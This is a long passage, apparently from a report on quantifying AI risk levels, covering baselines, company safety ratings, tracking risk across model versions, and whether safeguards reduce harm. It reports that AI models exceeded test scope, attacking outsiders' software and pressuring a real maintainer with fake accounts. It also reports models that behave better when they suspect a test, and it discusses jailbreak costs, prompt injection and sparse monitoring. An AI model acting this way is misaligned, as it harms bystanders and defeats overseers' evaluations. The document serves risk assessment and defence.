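The developer could truthfully say that its new model adds 10, 2 or 1 in 10,000 to the risk, depending on the baseline. The first figure measures how much AI has contributed to the risk. The second helps in deciding whether to upgrade, and the third in deciding whether withholding the model would protect anyone.

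A world without AI is the most informative baseline for the public, but also the hardest to observe. Caputo and colleagues mention biology tests that compare people who use a model with people who use only internet search. Such tests become harder to interpret as search engines and other everyday software include AI.

Several frameworks use competitors as a baseline for risk. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's allows the company to justify a release by arguing that it adds little risk relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because it would then be adding only a small amount of risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk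 and to invest in making the case for government regulation.

A good argument for this approach is that if extortion groups can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model loses customers without protecting anyone. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which notes that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

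However, every company can make the same argument at once. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and an extortion group needs only one of them for an attack. Removing any single model would change nothing, so each company can say that its marginal risk is zero. The five marginal risks then add up to zero, even though removing all five models would prevent the attack. A regulator that can set rules for all five companies should therefore consider the models' combined risk, even if each company is right about its own contribution.

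A moving baseline can also hide a gradual rise. Suppose the chance of the hospital attack is 0.0012, and each new model makes it a fifth higher than the model before. Each comparison with the previous model would show the same modest increase, but after twelve releases the chance would be about 0.0107, nearly nine times as high as at the start. An absolute risk level would eventually show the rise, but the bands are so wide that the level would stay at 5 for eleven releases and reach 6 only at the twelfth.

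Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline falls for every company that measures itself against the first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors do.

European railways have a stricter relative standard. Under the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Because this rules out even small increases in risk, a series of new systems can't become steadily more dangerous if the assessments are accurate. The word "overall" lets engineers accept more risk in one part of a system in return for less in another. Someone choosing between Alder and Birch would have to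 make the same kind of trade-off.

The principle suits railways because they have long accident records and new trains usually replace old ones. An AI model may have been on the market for only a few months when it becomes the baseline, and it often stays on the market after its successor is released.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a similar idea. Developers who sign it can skip some requirements, including certain independent evaluations, for a "similarly safe or safer model". To do so, they must compare the model with a "safe reference model", find no material increase in risk, and know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. This last condition will usually rule out using a rival's closed model as the reference.

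The reference model must either have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out. The first route limits gradual drift, because a model that was similar to its predecessor can't become a reference without its own full assessment. The second route is weaker, because an older model can qualify without a full assessment if the developer has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

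### Ratings of companies

Published safety grades usually apply to companies but are easily mistaken for grades of their models. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and safety research. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

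A few of the indicators are benchmark results for particular models, but most concern how the company behaves. A careful company can still build a dangerous system. The index describes how Mythos, a model from top-ranked Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Mistral ranks last, but that doesn't mean its models are more dangerous than Mythos, because a careless company can build a system too weak to do much damage.

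Company ratings also depend on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 16 per cent and Google DeepMind 12 per cent for risk governance, but the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F and Google DeepMind a C- for governance and accountability. Stelling and colleagues scored only published frameworks, while the institute also considered company structure and whistleblowing records. The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed.

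These ratings can still help readers decide how much to trust a risk level, because developers often assess their own models. A risk level of 5 is more trustworthy if it comes from a company that publishes its methods and lets outsiders test its models than if it comes from one that does neither.

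## Tracking one system through its versions

A developer that scores its own releases can keep the same workbook, the same time frame and often the same team, which is hard for rival companies to arrange. But a new version can still get a different risk level from the old one even if it is equally dangerous.

### Five reasons a level can change

Suppose the fictional chatbot's second version comes out and the hospital attack drops from level 5 to level 4. The estimate for the first version was 0.0012, only just above the boundary at 0.001, so any one of these changes could explain the drop:

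| What changed | Example | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Retraining lowers the chance that the chatbot can find the flaw from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.0006 |
| Its deployment | The developer starts checking customers' identities, and the chance that an extortion group tries falls from 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.00024 |
| The evidence | A larger set of tests puts the filter's failure rate at 0.2 instead of 0.3 | 0.0008 |
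| The rubric | A new severity table starts HSL-3 at 1,500 deaths instead of 700, so the attack becomes HSL-2 | 0.0012 |
| The assessors | A new team puts the chance that a group tries at 0.03 instead of 0.05 | 0.00072 |

Only the first two changes make patients safer. Deployment here includes the world around the system, so the level could also drop because hospitals had patched their software, even if the developer had done nothing.

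To find the cause, the team can score the old version again with the new evidence, rubric and assessors. If the old version now also gets a 4, the change in assessment caused the drop. If it still gets a 5, the new version or its deployment caused the drop. The team can separate those two by scoring the new version as if the developer had deployed it the same way as the old one. Rescoring the old version requires continued access to it, or a log detailed enough to replace it.

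The level can also stay the same when the model or the evidence about it changes. Suppose retraining halves the chance that the chatbot can find the flaw, while new tests double the filter's estimated failure rate to 0.6. The estimate stays at 0.0012 and the level at 5, even though the developer has made its model safer and learned that the old version was twice as dangerous as previously thought.

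### An asteroid that stayed the same

In early 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 changed level on the Torino Scale several times purely because of new evidence. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and, like a risk level, combines the probability of a collision with the damage it would do. Astronomers discovered the asteroid in December 2024, and by late January its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent, which was enough for level 3.

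NASA's estimate kept rising to a peak of 1 in 32, or 3.1 per cent, before two days of observations cut it to 1 in 360 and the level to 1, according to Space.com's *NASA massively lowers impact risk of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*. The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent on 18 February, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. On 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its *Final Notification* (2025), which gave a probability of 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 25,000. That put the asteroid at level 0, which requires a probability below 1 in 1,000 for an object of its size.

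The asteroid's orbit did not change. At first, astronomers knew only that it would cross somewhere along a strip of space that included Earth. If the strip is 100 Earths long and every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the strip to 32 Earths and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. If they shorten it again and Earth is outside, the chance falls almost to zero. Even at the peak, the asteroid had a 97 per cent chance of missing, so astronomers had good reason to expect further observations to lower the level.

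Something similar can happen when testers follow up a suspicion about an AI model. The risk level goes up when they find that the model can spot flaws in hospital software, then comes down when they find that those flaws are useless on a real hospital network. Someone who saw only the levels would think the danger itself had risen and fallen.

AI assessors rarely have a case this simple. Astronomers could keep observing one object that obeys well-understood laws, but a developer may replace a model before anyone has settled the questions about it, so the evidence and the system change together.

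### Changing the rubric without losing the trend

Rubrics sometimes have to change. If a developer corrected the damage figure for HSL-4 when it released a new model, some cyberattacks would drop a level and the model would appear safer.

The remedy is linking, which means scoring the same system under both rubrics. Suppose a developer gets these results:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
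| Version 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Version 2 | Not scored | 6 |

The published levels would be 5 for version 1 and 6 for version 2. The difference comes from the change in rubric, since version 1 also gets a 6 on the new one.

It would be worth scoring version 2 on the old rubric to fill in the empty cell. If it gets a 5, neither rubric shows a difference between the versions. If it gets a 6, the versions differ, but only the old rubric shows it, because the new one has no boundary between them.

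If one version scores a level higher under a new rubric, the team shouldn't simply add one to every old level, because a change to one band affects only the scenarios in or near it. The team has to convert its whole log, which is quick if the assessors wrote down their estimates of probability, deaths and damage, and slow if they recorded only the bands. The same people should score under both rubrics. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether a level changed because of the rubric or the assessors.

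METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem with a measure of ability called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR updated its set of tasks and scored Claude Opus 4.5 on both the old set and the new one. The new tasks gave a tighter estimate, with the upper end of the range falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central figure. But the trend depended somewhat on which tasks were in the set, and METR couldn't directly compare growth rates over the whole period because it had not re-estimated all the models. Linking a long series therefore requires re-scoring several old versions as well as the latest one.

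### Changes too small to show

A stable rubric can still miss a steady rise. Suppose a scenario would kill 100,000 people, which is HSL-4, and its likelihood doubles with every release:

| Release | Likelihood | Expected deaths | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 90 | 1,100 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 45 | 2,200 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 22 | 4,400 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 in 11 | 8,900 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 in 6 | 17,800 | 8 |

Three updates in a row each double the risk, making it eight times as large, but the level stays the same. The fourth update doubles the risk again, and the level jumps to 8. People will probably react much worse to the developer's fifth release than to its second, although both doubled the risk.

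Growth in severity can stay hidden for longer because the severity bands are wider. If the death toll starts at 40,000 and doubles with each update, it stays in HSL-4 through six updates.

Developers can avoid this by publishing the estimate beside the level, or by comparing each release with the first one as well as the previous one. A warning when an estimate comes within a factor of two of a boundary would also help. In the example, the warning would have come with release 4.

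### From "very low" to "low" at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the longest public series of ratings for one kind of AI risk, and it uses words instead of numbers. The series began in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. These are the ratings so far:

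| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In its April rating, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) openly acknowledges that the risk drifted within the "very low" band. The label alone does not show this change.

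The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The danger is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research. This is the report's first threat model and concerns catastrophic harm, but SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) mistakenly calls it Threat Model 2 and says it covers "smaller hazards".

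A reader can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. Anthropic supports the rating with a chain of claims, but states them in similarly imprecise terms. For example, it calls expected harm from known misalignment "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely".

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. AISI had switched off the usual safeguards and allowed internet access. Mythos 5 attacked an unrelated software project, submitting malicious code and using fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real person, to accept it. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. AISI found no evidence of real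 harm.

Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, adds that the AISI incident was the main reason. According to the post, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts, and it acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

So the change came mainly from new evidence, and partly from extra caution because Anthropic hadn't finished examining it. Mythos 5 was the same model before and after the test. But since February, the system had changed from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 and Model 2, and the threat model, called "Sabotage" in the February *Risk Report* (2026), had a new name. The four ratings alone can't show how much each of these contributed.

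Rating the February model again with the later evidence would help, and some of that evidence is about Opus 4.6 itself. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before the February rating, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

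Mistaken beliefs about deployment can also undermine an old rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work were off for its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Any assessment made in that period on the assumption that the filters were on for everyone was wrong about the system. After such a discovery, developers could publish a revised rating for the earlier date and leave the original visible.

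### When newer models recognise the test

It can be hard to tell from falling rates of bad behaviour whether a developer has improved its models, as the follow-up to the AISI incident shows. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) first replayed the incident with a simulated internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes on its work so far, which showed or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Of the seven models they replayed the incident with, only the newer Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack.

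They then wrote 100 new scenarios, also simulated, and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The last three models came out after Mythos 5 and appear much better behaved, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used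 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks about 61 per cent of the time, as Mythos 5 does when it isn't suspicious. For Mythos 5.1 to attack in only 0.3 per cent of runs, it would have to be suspicious in 99.5 per cent of them. If it were suspicious in 80 per cent, it would still attack in about 12 per cent. Better training therefore probably explains part of the fall, unless the newer models recognised nearly every test or happened to recognise the ones in which they would have attacked. Either is possible, because models don't always write down their suspicions, as Anthropic notes in the system card for Mythos 5.

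The same system card describes Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. AISI's scenarios later showed rates of 60 and 8 per cent. A comparison between versions can miss a large difference if the tests don't include the situation in which it appears.

OpenAI's models show the opposite trend. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. Test awareness may distort this trend too, but by exaggerating the increase. Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for Sol and less than 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model that believes no real people are involved may attack more readily than it would on the real internet.

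Even a score of zero can mean different things. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If the next version of GPT-5.5 were better at getting around obstacles, its attack rate could rise even if it were no more willing to attack.

An assessor can convert such results into a range of levels. Suppose a scenario requires a model to attack an outsider, and the attack has a 5 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people. With an attack rate of 60 per cent, the likelihood is 0.03 and the level is 6. With a rate of 0.3 per cent, the likelihood is 0.00015 and the level is 4. Until someone tests the newer model in a way it doesn't recognise as a test, "4 to 6" describes the assessor's knowledge more accurately than either number alone.

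### What counts as a new version

Product names don't reliably show when a new assessment is due. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has more filters, so they are one model in two deployments. A model can also change without getting a new name, as when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much.

Whether a system counts as a new version depends on what changed. New weights make a new version, even if the name stays the same, while new tools, filters, instructions or customers make a new deployment of the old version. Either can move a risk level, so either should prompt at least a check. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the way an AI system makes decisions often changes with fine-tuning and new releases, and that an advanced system might even rewrite itself. A system that rewrote itself would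 have no release date to prompt a new assessment.

Developers also have to decide which versions a report covers. Anthropic's pilot report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, although both were on the market when the report appeared. The August 2026 report covered Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic's staff were using the model, so it could still do harm inside the company.

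OpenAI often documents smaller changes in an addendum to an existing system card. In May 2025, for example, it published addenda for Codex, which writes software, and for a new version of Operator, which operates a web browser. Both used versions of its o3 model. An addendum saves work by describing only what is new, but it relies on the original card for everything else. Readers therefore have to check whether a conclusion about a chatbot still holds for an agent that can operate a browser.

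### When to assess again

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on this. Its signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples cover most of the reasons for a change in level:

- The model's abilities or tendencies change, for example through further training or new tools.
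- People start to use the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- Better testing methods appear, or something casts doubt on the earlier tests.

If the developer changes the model on purpose, it must finish updating its report before the changed model reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Each update needs a log of what changed and why, which should help the AI Office tell whether a lower risk level comes from a safer model or a revised method.

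Between full assessments, the Code requires lighter tests at trigger points that the developer sets in advance, such as a date, an amount of training or a wider release. Many organisations also use key risk indicators, measurements that tend to change before or along with a risk. Each has a threshold that triggers action.

A developer can get these thresholds from the log of a risk level. For example, the hospital attack reaches level 6 at a likelihood of 0.01. If nothing else changes, the chance that an extortion group tries it would have to rise from 5 to about 42 per cent to reach that level. A worse filter can't raise the level by itself, but if the filter fails 97 per cent of the time, the threshold for attempts falls to about 13 per cent. The developer should therefore watch both the chance of an attempt and the filter's failure rate, and act well before either reaches its threshold.

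Estimating how often people try to misuse a model requires monitoring it after release. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. These cases are some of the best evidence for the step that the hospital assessors had to guess.

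Counts of detected cases also depend on how many transcripts the developer examines. One of Anthropic's internal monitors read only 0.2 per cent of some traffic, and the incidents behind the new rating occurred in that traffic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. At that rate, a monitor has about a 2 per cent chance of reading at least one of ten bad transcripts. If a developer raised the rate to 2 per cent, it would find about ten times as many incidents even if the model had not changed. A key risk indicator should therefore be the number of incidents per transcript examined, not the total count.

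### How long an assessment stays valid

The speed of AI progress gives a rough idea of how soon an assessment goes out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, the longest time horizon would roughly triple in the six months between two updates under the EU Code.

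This trend is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current rate. An error that affects every version equally largely cancels out of the trend.

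Progress in everyday work may be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of task length based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that the models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimated length is 33 times the length in the OpenAI data and 41 times the length in the Google data.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon may not raise risk tenfold, because the effect depends on whether a lack of ability is what currently prevents the harm. In the hospital attack, the chance that the chatbot can find the flaw is already 0.8. Raising that chance to 1 gives an estimate of 0.0015, and the level stays at 5.

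Suppose a different attack requires a model to work unaided for a month, and the chance that it can do so is 0.001. If the other steps have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.000015, and with 1,000 deaths the level is 3. If later versions become as good at working unaided as the chatbot is at finding flaws, the estimate rises to 0.012 and the level to 6. A developer could reasonably review the hospital attack once a year and the month-long attack with every release.

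Conclusions about ability can go out of date within months. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low. In early November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires AI to have roughly doubled the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. The threshold measures the speed of research, not expected harm, so crossing it doesn't prove that the August rating was wrong, but it does mean Anthropic has to justify that rating again with different facts.

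## Judging whether a mitigation reduced risk

A developer who says that a safeguard works could mean any of three things:

- It works as built. For example, a filter blocks the requests that its designers meant it to block.
- It changes a measured indicator. For example, testers now get past the chatbot's defences less often.
- It lowers expected harm. In the hospital scenario, this means fewer expected deaths.

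Each claim can be true while the next is false. A filter might block every request on its designers' list without stopping testers who phrase their requests differently. Even if it did lower the testers' success rate, patients might be no safer if the groups able to attack a hospital never needed the chatbot. Claiming a lower risk level requires more evidence than the other two claims because it is a claim about expected harm.

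Wisakanto and colleagues recommend tracking "key control indicators", which measure whether a particular safeguard is performing as expected. These indicators don't show whether the safeguard makes people safer.

Risk frameworks have often neglected the risks that remain after a mitigation or that the mitigation creates. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 frameworks that governments, companies and other organisations were using in late 2022. Only two considered these risks, both briefly. One, from the government of New South Wales, covers them with the question "Are there any residual risks?"

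PRA for AI allows a much more detailed answer, but its report card has no separate columns for inherent and residual risk. A team that wants both has to score the system twice and record which safeguards it assumed each time.

### Putting a measured effect into a scenario

To estimate the effect of a safeguard, assessors find the step that it acts on, change the probability of that step, and multiply again. In the hospital attack, the filter acts on the third of four steps. Without a filter, nothing stops the group at that point, so the probability of the step is 1 and the likelihood of the attack is 0.8 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.004. These are the results for filters of different quality:

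| Filter's failure rate | Likelihood | Expected deaths | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.004 | 4 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.0012 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.0008 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3% | 0.00012 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 2% | 0.00008 | 0.08 | 3 |

The original filter fails 30 per cent of the time, so it removes 70 per cent of the expected deaths, but the inherent and residual risk levels are both 5. Reducing the failure rate from 30 to 20 per cent lowers the residual level, but reducing it further to 3 per cent does not lower the level again.

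This method assumes that changing the filter doesn't change the likelihoods of the other steps. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how one step affects the likelihood of another, which can matter a great deal for safeguards. Suppose 100 groups ask for help with an attack. The old filter lets 30 of them through, and 3 of those go on to kill about 1,000 people each. A new filter lets only 10 through. If skill at getting past filters were unrelated to skill at attacking hospitals, we would expect one of those 10 to succeed. But the two skills probably go together. If all 3 of the dangerous groups are among the 10, the new filter prevents no deaths. Its failure rate has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, but the chance of mass deaths after a failure has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, so the overall likelihood is still 0.0012.

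Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest using scenarios to find the steps that contribute most to the risk, so that developers know where to put safeguards. But in a simple chain like this one, halving any step halves the result, so the size of a step is little help in deciding where to act. The developer should look for the step it can reduce most easily.

### Large reductions that leave the level unchanged

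The risk table is least sensitive to mitigations when the potential harm is most severe. For globally catastrophic harm (HSL-6), the risk levels are 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 6 as likelihood falls from LL-8 to LL-1. Each of the seven steps is a tenfold cut in likelihood, but four of them leave the risk level unchanged.

For example, a mitigation that cuts the chance of 500 million deaths from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20 reduces expected deaths by 225 million but leaves the level at 9. Cutting the chance from 1 in 99 to 1 in 101 reduces expected deaths by only about 100,000 but lowers the level to 8. A developer could therefore lower the level more easily by choosing a system near a boundary than by choosing an effective safeguard.

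Across all six severity bands, a tenfold cut leaves the level unchanged in 14 of 42 cases. The table works best for HSL-3, where the level stays the same in one of seven cases.

Mitigations that limit damage are even easier to miss, because the severity bands are wider. If hospital backup systems cut an attack's death toll from 30,000 to 1,000, the harm stays in HSL-3.

Teams can avoid this range compression by reporting how many times smaller the expected harm has become. The original filter cuts it by a factor of 3.3 (0.004 ÷ 0.0012). Errors in the other steps also cancel out of this ratio. If the chance that an extortion group tries is really 0.01 instead of 0.05, both likelihoods are five times too high, but the ratio is still 3.3. The number of deaths prevented depends on the other steps, so a team deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost still needs to estimate those steps.

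### When another scenario sets the headline figure

A mitigation can also lower the level of one scenario without changing the system's overall figure, because that figure is the highest level of any scenario. Suppose the chatbot has two scenarios at level 5, the hospital attack and an attack on a water supply that would also kill about 1,000 people. The developer makes two improvements, one after the other:

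| | Hospital attack | Water attack | Total expected deaths | Headline level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0012 (level 5) | 0.0015 (level 5) | 2.7 | 5 |
| After a better filter | 0.00008 (level 3) | 0.0015 (level 5) | 1.58 | 5 |
| After closer checks on water-system queries | 0.00008 (level 3) | 0.0009 (level 4) | 0.98 | 4 |

The filter prevents 1.12 expected deaths and the checks prevent 0.6, but the headline figure changes only after the checks. If the developer had made the improvements in the opposite order, the filter would have seemed responsible for the change.

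The levels for separate dimensions of society may not help here, because both attacks threaten critical infrastructure. The tallied risk matrix would show the hospital attack moving from LL-6 to LL-4. A developer reporting on a mitigation should therefore publish the matrix from before and after, or at least list every scenario the mitigation was supposed to affect.

### Protection layers

Chemical engineers use a simpler method, called layer of protection analysis, to estimate how much safeguards reduce risk. They estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. If a tank starts to overfill once in ten years, an operator misses the alarm 1 time in 10, and an automatic valve fails 1 time in 100, the tank will spill about once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates one spill in 100,000 years, it needs another safeguard that cuts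 the risk tenfold.

The method deals in factors of ten. A safeguard normally has to fail no more than 1 time in 10 to count at all, so the chatbot's original filter would get no credit. For automatic safety systems that act only occasionally, such as the valve, the international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
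|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Each likelihood band in PRA for AI spans a factor of ten, so a safeguard that cuts risk tenfold moves a scenario down exactly one band.

Testers need evidence to place a safeguard in this table, and they need much more of it to support a lower failure rate. To be 95 per cent confident that a filter fails less than 1 time in 10, they need 29 independent attempts without a failure. They need 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. The result holds only for attacks like the ones they tried.

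Another problem with applying integrity levels to AI is that someone whose request a chatbot refuses can ask again, whereas a valve that closes has dealt with the overfilling tank. If a misuser can make 100 independent attempts, keeping the chance that at least one succeeds below 10 per cent requires a failure rate below about 1 in 950 per attempt. Banning suspicious accounts helps by limiting the number of attempts, even if it doesn't make each refusal more reliable.

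### Whether safeguards fail together

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Otherwise the correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

Take a harm in HSL-4 with a 1 in 2 chance of happening, and safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10:

| Safeguards | Chance that they fail | Likelihood of harm | Level |
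|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 2 | 8 |
| One | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 7 |
| Two, independent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 6 |
| Two, where the second fails in half the cases that defeat the first | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 | 7 |

In the last row, the second safeguard halves the risk instead of cutting it tenfold, so the level stays the same as with one safeguard. The level would reach 6 only if the second safeguard failed in fewer than a fifth of the cases where the first fails.

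In layer of protection analysis, engineers count a safeguard only if it doesn't share a cause of failure with one they have already counted. An alarm and a valve that rely on the same sensor count as one layer.

AI developers also use several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes this "defense in depth" at each stage of a model's life. Researchers first contain a new model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. When staff begin to use it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, blocking safeguards and monitoring protect against misuse by the public.

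Some of these layers are probably more independent than others. A sandbox doesn't depend on the model refusing, so it may still stop a request that gets past the refusals. But if a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then builds a filter from a similar model with similar examples, an unusual request could easily get past both. One mistake in a settings file can also turn off several filters at once. Wisakanto and colleagues call for better ways to identify correlated failures across AI systems, and the same problem arises among the safeguards of a single system.

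Testers can measure the dependence by trying the second safeguard on the attacks that got past the first. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attacks defeat the refusals. If the filter stops 90 of those 100, the two safeguards together fail 1 time in 100, but if it stops only 50, they fail 1 time in 20. In both cases, testing each safeguard separately on all 1,000 attacks could show that each fails 1 time in 10.

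### What recent tests of safeguards measured

Most published tests of AI safeguards concern jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to help with something its safeguards should prevent. Their results depend heavily on how hard the testers try.

xAI used fixed sets of requests and attacks. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), the company gave the model harmful requests, then combined such requests with ready-made jailbreak templates. In chat mode, the model refused almost all of the requests, even under attack.

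*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

The two tests covered different versions of Grok, so they don't contradict each other. But a fixed set of attacks can't show what a determined attacker would achieve. An extortion group that hopes to make millions can easily spend $300, so for the hospital attack, an assessor should give little credit to a filter that can be broken for that amount, however well it does against a standard list of attacks.

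Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) addresses this problem by testing defences against attackers who adapt to them. The attacks are hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task, such as an email it has to summarise.

Another approach measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for 54 models, using attacks from public competitions and keeping its test items private to keep them out of training data. In November 2026, its figures for chemical weapons were 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

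The gap between these models depends on how many attempts an attacker makes. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them would succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time with Neon and 51 per cent with Astra, so the fourfold difference per attempt shrinks to less than twofold. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an attacker can learn from failures or keep repeating the same mistake.

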